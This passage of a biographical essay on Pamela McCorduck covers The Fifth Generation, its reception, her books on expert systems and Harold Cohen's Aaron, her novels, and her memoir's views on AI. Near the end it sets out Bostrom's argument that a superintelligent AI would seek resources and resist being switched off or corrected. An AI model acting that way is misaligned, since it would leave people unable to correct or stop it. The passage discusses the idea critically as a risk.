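The United States had pioneered the technology but had no plan of its own. The book called for an American project on the scale of the moon landing, and warned of the "wimpish end" of the American century if the country did nothing. This proposal was the weakest part of the argument. Even if knowledge was about to become as valuable as the book claimed, it didn't follow that a ten-year national program to build a special kind of computer was the way to profit from it.

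McCorduck and Feigenbaum disliked their editor's revisions so much that they threatened to withdraw the book and return the advance. In her memoir, McCorduck recalled delivering the manuscript "within eighteen months", but that can't be right, because elsewhere in the memoir she describes the book as already out by April 1983, about a year after the auction.

### Praise, and another fight with Weizenbaum

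The book became a best seller in Japan and the United States, and McCorduck put its worldwide sales at about half a million, including unauthorized copies. Michael Joseph, the publisher of her first two novels, brought it out in Britain with an endorsement from the computer maker Clive Sinclair. Congress held hearings on the Japanese project and invited Feigenbaum to testify. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* accepted the book's picture of two countries competing for first place. Pankuch (1984), in *The Fifth Generation*, a review for a chemistry newsletter, admitted he had never cared for AI, but he read the book while snowbound and was soon engrossed. Birss, in *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a review for a New Zealand newspaper, described it as "a call to arms".

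Some of the sharpest criticism came from AI researchers. McCarthy reviewed the book for the magazine *Reason*, and Haddad (1984), in *fifth generation*, reposted the review on the computer network Usenet. McCarthy thought "knowledge information processing", Japan's term for what the new computers would do, was vague and committed the project to no specific performance. At a dinner in Washington in April 1983, Roger Schank of Yale and Harry Pople of the University of Pittsburgh attacked Feigenbaum, who wasn't there. Pople complained that Feigenbaum was overselling expert systems and raising hopes they could never meet. McCorduck asked Schank, who sold such systems himself, whether his product was a fraud. Reddy told her afterward that the attacks were all professional jealousy, and she agreed. But she later came close to Pople's view, acknowledging that companies had commercialized expert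 systems too early and that the systems were fragile.

Weizenbaum reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books on October 27, 1983. The book warned that intellectuals who ignored the computer would end up "in a quaint museum of the intellect". He quoted the passage with the reference to the computer blanked out, and suggested that it could have been Goebbels addressing German intellectuals in 1933. McCorduck remembered him comparing her and Feigenbaum to Mussolini, Hitler and Pinochet, but he named Goebbels, Marx, Pinochet and Stalin. The tactic was unfair either way, because almost any demand that people keep up with the times sounds sinister with "national socialism" inserted into it.

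McCorduck believed that Weizenbaum was most shocked by her Geriatric Robot, an imaginary machine that bathes and feeds old people and never tires of their stories. She had written it as comic relief and put it back after the editor cut it. Weizenbaum did attack the robot, which he said would lie to old people by claiming to enjoy listening to them. But he also wrote at length about weapons. The book promised "other compelling reasons" besides defense for an American project, and he complained that the remaining forty pages contained none. He gave little weight to the book's central argument, which was economic. He expected Japan to produce some remarkable hardware but nothing radically ahead of American designs, and he saw very little prospect of full success.

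The review also called Feigenbaum the principal author. In their reply in *The New York Review of Books*, he and McCorduck said that his name came first only because F precedes M, and that they shared the credit and blame equally. She had to make this point often. *Newsweek*'s cover story mentioned the book and Feigenbaum but not her. A *Time* reporter used some of the book's best passages without mentioning her or the book. When she protested, he apologized and explained that she had been so quiet in his office that he assumed she'd had little to do with the book.

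### What became of the forecast

The ten-year program ended in 1992, after the Japanese government had spent roughly $400 million. The schedule and spending were close to what Japan had announced, but the results fell short. Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe of MIT evaluated the project in 1993, and McCorduck summarized their findings in her memoir. They found that ICOT's specialized machines reached their original goals at peak performance, but the project dropped its goals for natural language, produced no useful applications, and did little to advance knowledge-based systems. Their verdict is more convincing because Feigenbaum had promoted the project and had no motive to be hard on it.

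Off-the-shelf components improved so quickly that special-purpose machines became pointless. Some people also blamed the programming language. In *Transcript of Episode 20* of The Jim Rutt Show, host Jim Rutt told McCorduck that her book had led him to learn Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. He soon expected the Japanese to fail, because the number of possible chains of inference explodes unless the program has a way to rule some out.

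Feigenbaum's own principle should have made him and McCorduck more cautious. If a simple method of inference is enough once a program has the right knowledge, then very fast inference is not the most important thing to build. Feigenbaum and Shrobe concluded that the lack of ways to handle large bodies of knowledge had been a much bigger problem for AI than the lack of parallel machines. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also assumed that the country with the national plan would take the lead. The Pentagon's research agency did start a large program, Strategic Computing, in 1983, but aimed it at military uses, as Weizenbaum had feared. The United States and China lead in AI today.

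The project's defenders say it trained a generation of young Japanese scientists and showed that Japan could innovate in computer design. McCorduck also reported an argument that its several levels of programming anticipated deep learning. The comparison is weak, because a deep learning system learns the contents of its layers from data, whereas programmers wrote ICOT's levels.

A better defense of the book is that knowledge and computing did become central to national wealth. Some of its smaller predictions also look good. One was a newspaper that would learn what amused or angered its readers by watching them browse, then tell them about groups organized for or against whatever had angered them. Weizenbaum replied that such a system would serve the police just as well. Both were describing something people now use every day.

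### *The Universal Machine* and *The Rise of the Expert Company*

*The Universal Machine: Confessions of a Technological Optimist*, a collection of connected essays on the computer's effects around the world, came out in 1985. Bibliographies that give 1986 list a later edition. McCorduck gave part of her case for optimism at Santa Clara University in January 1986, in reply to the anthropologist Ashley Montagu. She said that tools are human thought made visible, so meeting another aspect of ourselves in the computer can't be dehumanizing. This was a good answer to people who thought of machines as alien, but weapons are also human thought made visible, so a tool's human origin doesn't prevent it from being dehumanizing.

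Her agent and editors liked the book. *The New York Times* gave it to a reviewer who, by her account, called himself a humanist, hated computers and savaged it. She could usually laugh at such reviews, but not this one, because she thought she had made deep points in the book.

McCorduck wrote *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), about businesses that used expert systems, with Feigenbaum and Nii. She openly said that one reason she wrote it was to help pay for new windows in the drafty Princeton house she and Traub had bought. The three authors conducted a long series of interviews at companies such as the oil services firm Schlumberger. Visiting firms that already use expert systems is a good way to learn what the systems can do, though it reveals little about how often they fail.

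In March 1987 she asked in her journal why she couldn't get excited about the subject. It lacked the grand ideas she was used to, and the success stories were all basically alike. The most interesting person in the book, in hindsight, was Ed Mahler, a chemist at DuPont. He thought companies didn't need special machines or knowledge engineers, because a chemist with a laptop and a way to question himself could write down his own rules. This more or less happened, and it ruined the business plans of firms that had hoped to sell the machines or the engineers' services.

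### *Aaron's Code*

In September 1986 the painter Harold Cohen came to dinner and suggested that McCorduck write a book about him. Cohen had represented Britain at the Venice Biennale in 1966, moved to California two years later and learned to program. He then largely disappeared from the art world to work on Aaron, a program that made drawings.

Cohen gave Aaron general rules about drawing instead of pictures to copy. The rules covered, for example, how one object can hide another behind it, and how smaller objects higher in a picture look farther away. Aaron chose where to begin, which shapes to draw, where to put them and when to stop. It couldn't see the paper, so it kept an internal record of the whole drawing and checked it before making each new mark. Its choices were partly random, so no two drawings were alike, and Cohen never intervened once a drawing had begun. The early drawings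 were abstract, built from simple elements such as angles and closed forms, but by the late 1980s Aaron was drawing people, plants and rocks. It couldn't color its drawings until the late 1990s, so Cohen colored them by hand.

McCorduck argued that the real work of art was the program, which she saw as a new kind of self-portrait that showed how the artist thought as he worked. Cohen had become a "meta-artist", an artist whose work itself made art. But she also wrote that the artist of the drawings was "unquestionably Aaron", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a self-portrait. If the rules express Cohen's mind, then the drawings are at least partly his. The self-portrait is the more persuasive idea, because Aaron's knowledge of art came from Cohen.

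In 1991, after the book was out, she decided that Aaron was something like a complex adaptive system, in which simple rules give rise to complex behavior. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann agreed that this described how Aaron made each drawing but was less sure that it described the program as a whole. His doubt was reasonable, because by her own definition such systems adapt through learning or evolution, while Aaron improved because Cohen kept rewriting it.

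McCorduck was as interested in people's reactions to the drawings as in the theory. Visitors to her apartment would admire a large Cohen painting, then visibly reconsider when she told them a computer had made it. When she presented his work to the Reality Club, Brockman's discussion group in New York, an uproar broke out over whether it was art.

She was tougher on Cohen than she had been on the founders of AI. She told him his stories were too well rehearsed, and he took offense at drafts in which she described him as paternalistic toward Aaron and saw misogyny in his art. When he asked why she didn't consult other experts, she replied that she trusted her own observations. She added that she hadn't used the interviews for *Machines Who Think* to check one another either, though a casual reader might suppose she had.

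Brockman had yelled at her for even considering the book, since nobody in the New York art world knew Cohen. Editors liked the questions it raised but not the cost of printing an art book. W. H. Freeman, which had published *Machines Who Think*, finally took it. McCorduck says the book came out in September 1990, though many bibliographies list it under 1991. Simon reviewed it generously, but hardly anyone else noticed it, which left her worried about her own instincts.

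### *The Futures of Women* and her journalism

McCorduck's next book, *The Futures of Women* (1996), written with Nancy Ramsey, was not about AI. Some bibliographies date it to 1997, from a later edition. It used scenario planning, a method companies use when the future is too uncertain to forecast. Planners identify the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict, then write a detailed story for each of several ways those forces might turn out. Without having to decide which story is likeliest, they ask which of today's plans would still work in each one and which early signs would show that it was coming true.

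Ramsey and McCorduck wrote four such stories about women's lives in the twenty-first century: a backlash against women's rights, a golden age of equality, a future in which gains and losses cancel out, and one in which women build separate institutions and do well. According to Edge, a website that grew out of the Reality Club, CNN based a two-part documentary on the book. They also wrote a study of women in information technology for the National Science Foundation.

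Much of her other work was for magazines. Dozens of new popular science magazines appeared in the early 1980s, and she wrote for some of them as well as for *Cosmopolitan*, *Redbook*, *Omni* and *The New York Times*. She called journalism basically frustrating, except for her later work as a contributing editor of *Wired*. She also served on the board of the PEN American Center, the writers' organization, and became its vice president. In December 1985 Norman Mailer joked, in a letter inviting PEN's members to a congress, that nobody paid attention to writers. McCorduck wondered in her journal why anyone should. She had been reading contemporary American fiction, much of which featured no technology newer than the telephone and the internal combustion engine.

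## Late novels, the memoir and her last views on AI, 2001–2021

In 2001 Edge asked its contributors which questions had disappeared, and McCorduck chose *Can machines think?* She wrote that people had fought over it for three decades, until the answer became "Of course" and they began asking how to make machines think better. She thought the question had disappeared for social reasons, because the Western intellectuals who took their identity from their intelligence had grown too old to ask it with any conviction, and machines were thinking all around them. She acknowledged that machines didn't yet think like Einstein, but added that most people didn't either.

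In *Machines Who Think*, a web page for the 2004 edition of her history, McCorduck again took up whether smart computers really think. She answered no if thinking can happen only inside a human skull, and yes if it includes making difficult judgments and acting on them. The second definition is close to the one Feigenbaum gave her in 1960, and it settles the question only for people who already accept that kind of definition.

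### The 2004 edition and Philip Mirowski

Simon had urged her to bring the book back into print. In an email a few months before he died in February 2001, he told her that more machines were thinking every day and that he expected every one of them to want a copy.

The 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think* ran to almost 600 pages, compared with 375 for the original. McCorduck left the original text unchanged. *Pamela McCorduck and A.K. Peters (eds): Machines who think* (2004), a review whose title mistakes the publisher for a co-editor, called this brave in a field with so many hopes and disappointments. She added two timelines and a 30,000-word afterword that brought the story up to date. One timeline followed AI in the narrow sense, and the other placed it in the long history of how people collect, organize and pass on information. She thought this role for AI had become visible only with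 the web.

In the afterword she compared AI, suddenly famous around 1980, to a celebrity "stalked by paparazzi". She also wrote about the robots she had seen at a meeting in the summer of 2003. When some people thought she was too hard on them, she replied that the best entry in a desert race for driverless vehicles in March 2004 had stopped after just over seven miles. On the web page she noted that AI researchers often dropped good ideas because the computers of the day were too weak for them, and that later generations rediscovered them; neural networks soon became the best example.

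The New York Times' *Pamela McCorduck, Historian of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 80* (2021) reported that Philip Mirowski praised her powers of observation and conversational style in an *AI Magazine* review of this edition. Mirowski, an economist and historian at Notre Dame, was actually reviewing the 1979 book. The mistake may have started with McCorduck's web page, where she listed his opening praise, but not the criticism that followed, among comments on the new edition.

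Mirowski thought that no popular history of AI had been more successful than McCorduck's, and that most later ones had taken their timeline and plot from hers. He objected to the plot, including her claim that AI did not begin as a search for solutions to practical problems. He argued that AI split off from operations research, whose practitioners had done well with clearly defined problems but risked becoming a service department, like accounting. Newell and Simon wanted to work on the messier problems that generals and chief executives dealt with, which required programs with something like judgment.

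Mirowski's version explains several things that McCorduck's leaves unexplained. Operations research already had a home in business schools, so it makes sense that AI researchers found their first jobs there, including in the building where McCorduck typed. Much of the early money came from military officials who wanted help with command and logistics. The Logic Theorist came out of the RAND Corporation, a military think tank where people already expected a researcher to turn ideas into code. Mirowski even suggested that a 1950 RAND group on "robotology" was a better turning point than the Dartmouth workshop, though he offered less evidence for that.

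He based part of his case on the transcripts of McCorduck's own interviews. He found Simon's opinions throughout her book, except for Simon's view that AI and operations research had developed together. But his account fits Newell and Simon better than it fits McCarthy. McCorduck recalled on Lex Fridman's podcast that McCarthy got the idea from a lecture he heard as a student in 1949 and simply thought it would be fun.

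### Two novels set in Santa Fe

By then McCorduck and Traub were dividing their time between New York and Santa Fe, New Mexico. Scientists at the Santa Fe Institute look for rules that hold across very different complex systems, such as economies and ecosystems. The institute and the landscape drew her back to fiction after 35 years. In *Pamela McCorduck, "The Edge of Chaos"* (2008), a discussion on the online community The WELL, she was asked why she had returned to fiction. She first answered, "damned if I know!" A few hours later she added that fiction could deal with irrationality, missed connections and deep passions in a way that nonfiction couldn't.

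The main characters of *The Edge of Chaos* (2007) are Judith Greenwood, a scientist who fears she has taken one risk too many, and Molloy, a financier who has lost everything except his money. Other characters include an archaeologist who regrets having taken too few risks, a gallery owner and a fugitive filmmaker. Judith teaches Molloy about complexity by email, though he would much rather have the lessons in person. McCorduck based one character on an unhappy gay classmate from her 1950s high school. She had never heard from him again, and in the novel she gave him a happy life.

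The title refers to an idea about how systems learn. A completely ordered system can't take in anything new, while in a chaotic one no pattern lasts long enough to build on. Between the two is a narrow region where a system can take in something new and keep it, and Judith tells Molloy that life exists there, as a "compromise between order and surprise". Some complexity scientists also proposed that evolution drives living things toward this region. In "The Edge of Chaos", a set of notes last updated in 2025, a skeptic objects that what it means for a system to be in this region is badly defined, and that the evolutionary argument rests on a mistake. The novel doesn't depend on the evolutionary claim, since McCorduck wanted the idea mainly for her characters, each of whom is on the edge of something.

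In McCorduck's *Bounded Rationality* (2012), Judith and Molloy are married and give Santa Fe's most sought-after Sunday dinners. Then the attacks of September 11, 2001, happen, followed by an autumn with two deaths, a car accident and quarrels between fathers and sons. The title is Simon's term, which the 2012 blog post *Bounded Rationality, by Pamela McCorduck* explains as meaning that people decide with limited information, limited minds and limited time. Simon concluded that they look until they find an option that is good enough, instead of comparing every option and choosing the best, as economists had assumed. McCorduck planned a third Santa Fe novel, which never appeared.

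McCorduck published four novels: *Familiar Relations*, *Working to the End* and the two set in Santa Fe. WIAReport credits her with three, and *The Artificial Intelligence Historian* calls *Bounded Rationality* her third. The biography attached to the Computer History Museum's *AI Is Already Here, For Good Or Bad* (2020), an excerpt from her memoir, correctly lists four novels, among eleven books in all. The error may come from the publisher's blurb for *Bounded Rationality*, which gives ten books, three of them novels. The total is ten only if it includes *Bounded Rationality*, which brings the number of novels to four. Aupperlee also mistakenly called *Machines Who Think* a novel.

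### *This Could Be Important*

The memoir takes its title from what McCorduck spent decades telling serious thinkers about AI. She believed that AI and the humanities belonged together because they asked the same questions about the nature of thought, memory, the self, beauty, love and ethics. She thought the Western tradition had answered these questions with "assertions or hand-waving", whereas a programmer has to state an answer precisely enough for a computer to carry it out.

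This is unfair to philosophers, and people still have to choose among precise answers. McCorduck herself gave a good example. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing wanted everyone who works with data to learn fairness, accountability, transparency, ethics, security and safety, and McCorduck commented that fairness has several definitions. A programmer can write code for any of them, but choosing among them takes the kind of argument that humanists have always had. The example therefore supports her conclusion that the two fields need each other, but not her low opinion of what came before. She also rejected the claim by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, that people need AI to tell them who they are, which she thought was still a job for the humanities.

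She was bitter about the intellectuals who wouldn't listen. Most humanists had dismissed AI, she wrote, and for decades most philosophers had offered parables to prove that machines weren't really thinking. She made an exception for Daniel Dennett, who had always taken the field seriously. She had some success at Columbia, where the provost delivered a speech she had drafted, almost word for word, at the dedication of the computer science building in 1983. Simon, sitting next to her, asked if she knew whose ideas those were. She assumed he meant his own, but he said they also belonged to Newell and to Alan Perlis, a founder of Carnegie Mellon's computer science department.

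The skeptics had better reasons than McCorduck allowed. By 1995, expert systems had proved fragile and the Fifth Generation project had fallen short, so a professor might have ignored AI for those reasons rather than out of snobbery.

McCorduck also explained why she had cared so much. As a young woman she had heard that women mustn't be too clever and that her typing speed was the most valuable thing she had to offer. She once blurted out to Harold Cohen that if intelligence could exist outside the male skull, then all of that was stupid.

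### Smarter minds and present harms

In November 1974 she wrote in her journal that she would now welcome a new form of intelligence living in parallel with people. Around the same time, Simon asked if she would accept "beasties" that carried on human values flawlessly, presumably in place of humans, and was surprised that she didn't say no at once. She felt much the same 45 years later. In the excerpt published by the Computer History Museum, she looked forward to living among smarter minds, as she always had among smarter people. She thought humans would endure, but "possibly not as the dominant species", and that their non-biological descendants might take that position. She complained that people told frightening stories about the future as if they had no say in it.

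In 2004 McCorduck called the dangerous scenarios for AI "entirely plausible" but said the gamble was worth taking. In her memoir she called subjugation or destruction by machines "possible, if unlikely", and remote. She worried most about whatever people weren't clever enough to imagine.

By 2019 she was more troubled by harms that had already occurred. For years she had hoped, without quite admitting it to herself, that AI would be free of sexism and other bigotry. "How wrong I was," she wrote. Programmers, most of them white or Asian men, decided how to label the first images and how much weight to give each fact. The programs then learned from many thousands of past human decisions and picked up whatever prejudice those contained. She also wrote about companies and governments that spied on people through their data, and about bots that lied to voters. When she had a puzzling illness that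 doctors couldn't cure, she considered giving her medical records to a Silicon Valley firm that searched millions of research papers for remedies. She decided against it because she no longer trusted Silicon Valley.

### Her quarrel with the alarmists

In a chapter called "The Male Gaze", McCorduck tried to explain the wave of alarm about AI in the mid-2010s. The film critic Laura Mulvey had argued in 1975 that movies calm men's anxieties by keeping women passive, as things to look at. McCorduck thought she could replace "women" with "AI" in many of Mulvey's sentences. She told friends that privileged white men had always been the smartest people on the block and felt threatened by something that might be smarter.

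This may be true of some of them, but people who fear for their status can still be right about the danger. She had overlooked this with Weizenbaum too. Her own chapter also weakens the theory, because she quotes the software engineer Ellen Ullman's warning that people lose agency as algorithms create other algorithms. On the podcast that same year, McCorduck said people had good reason to fear AI, "because it can get out of hand".

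She took the arguments more seriously in "Doing the Right Things", where she discussed the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called controlling AI the essential task of the age. McCorduck agreed that it was one essential task, along with saving the planet, preserving democracy and reducing inequality, but she thought complete control was "a brittle illusion".

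McCorduck also argued that halting AI would take a worldwide consensus, because many countries were doing the research and any country that gave it up would fall behind. She thought it unseemly for privileged people to block something that might bring knowledge and ease to the majority who had neither. She cited the AI researcher Eric Horvitz, who said that AI could prevent many of the 40,000 deaths a year from medical accidents.

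McCorduck wanted people to work out the rules for AI slowly. She expected society to get its first privacy rules wrong, and its second, but thought each version would come closer to being right. Her model was a hundred-year study of AI's effects that Horvitz and his wife had endowed at Stanford, with a new report every five years. She had less patience with the Future of Life Institute, whose 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons struck her as sloppy and full of loopholes.

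Bostrom's argument is harder to answer than this suggests. He holds that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better with more resources and without anyone switching it off. If it is more capable than the people trying to correct it, they may not get a second attempt. Trial and error works for privacy law because legislators can repeal a bad law. People have the agency she spoke of mainly before such a machine exists, and her point that no country can risk stopping implies that they have less of it than she thought. If complete control is impossible, there is more reason to worry. Once humans are no longer the dominant species, their welfare depends on the goals of the one that is.

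McCorduck admitted that she used to think of more intelligence as like more virtue. She gave up this view when she wrote about bias, but in her last chapter she still described enhanced intelligence as wisdom. Bostrom directly denies this in the first step of his argument. Her slow approach is sensible if the first serious failure leaves people able to fix it, but she never showed that it would.

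In 2019 McCorduck wrote that machine learning worked only in a single domain, a judgment that soon became outdated. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, one model that could write computer programs, translate between languages and pass a simulated bar exam.

In 2020 the Computer History Museum published *The Future*, an excerpt from the memoir's last chapter. The museum's editors praised her in their introduction for siding neither with those who thought AI would bring salvation nor with those who thought it would bring destruction. But in the chapter she placed herself with the Hellenic view, which welcomes artificial minds, and said she was still an optimist. She ended with a line that Traub had given her in a frame, "And wherefore was it glorious?" In Mary Shelley's novel, the dying Victor Frankenstein says this to a frightened ship's crew as he urges them on through the Arctic ice, but they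 insist on turning back and the captain agrees. McCorduck took the line as a call to be brave about AI.

### The gift, her death and later histories

Traub had spent years collecting early calculating machines at European flea markets and at an annual auction in Cologne. In 2012 he and McCorduck visited Colmar in Alsace, expecting a museum exhibit on the arithmometer, a mechanical calculator that Thomas de Colmar made in the nineteenth century. The curators stared at them blankly, and someone thought a few of the machines might be in a warehouse outside town.

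Traub died suddenly in 2015. Three years later McCorduck gave Carnegie Mellon his letters and other writings, rare books by Charles Babbage, and more than fifty calculators, encryption devices and early computers. The Traub-McCorduck Collection includes two Enigma machines, which the German military used to encrypt messages in the Second World War. According to Aupperlee, about 350 are thought to survive, and around 70 are on display in museums and institutions.

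After forty years in New York, McCorduck had moved back to California to be near her family. She died on October 18, 2021, nine days before her 81st birthday. Feigenbaum said he had kept three deep friendships from his early days in the field, then added, "Now I have only two." He called her a bridge between AI and the humanities. Reddy credited her with introducing many people to AI. He remembered her as gracious and friendly when he was a graduate student at Stanford, though he did not know then that she wanted to be an author. Keith Webster, Carnegie Mellon's dean of libraries, said *The Fifth Generation* had changed the course of his career after a professor handed it to him in 1984.

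Historians still use *Machines Who Think*, often alongside work on very different subjects. *Works Cited*, the bibliography of a Cambridge project on the history of AI, lists the 1979 edition with studies of credit surveillance, trucking regulation and race in computing. Others cite the book to disagree with it, as Mirowski did over operations research and Jeff Shrager did in 2024 over ELIZA.
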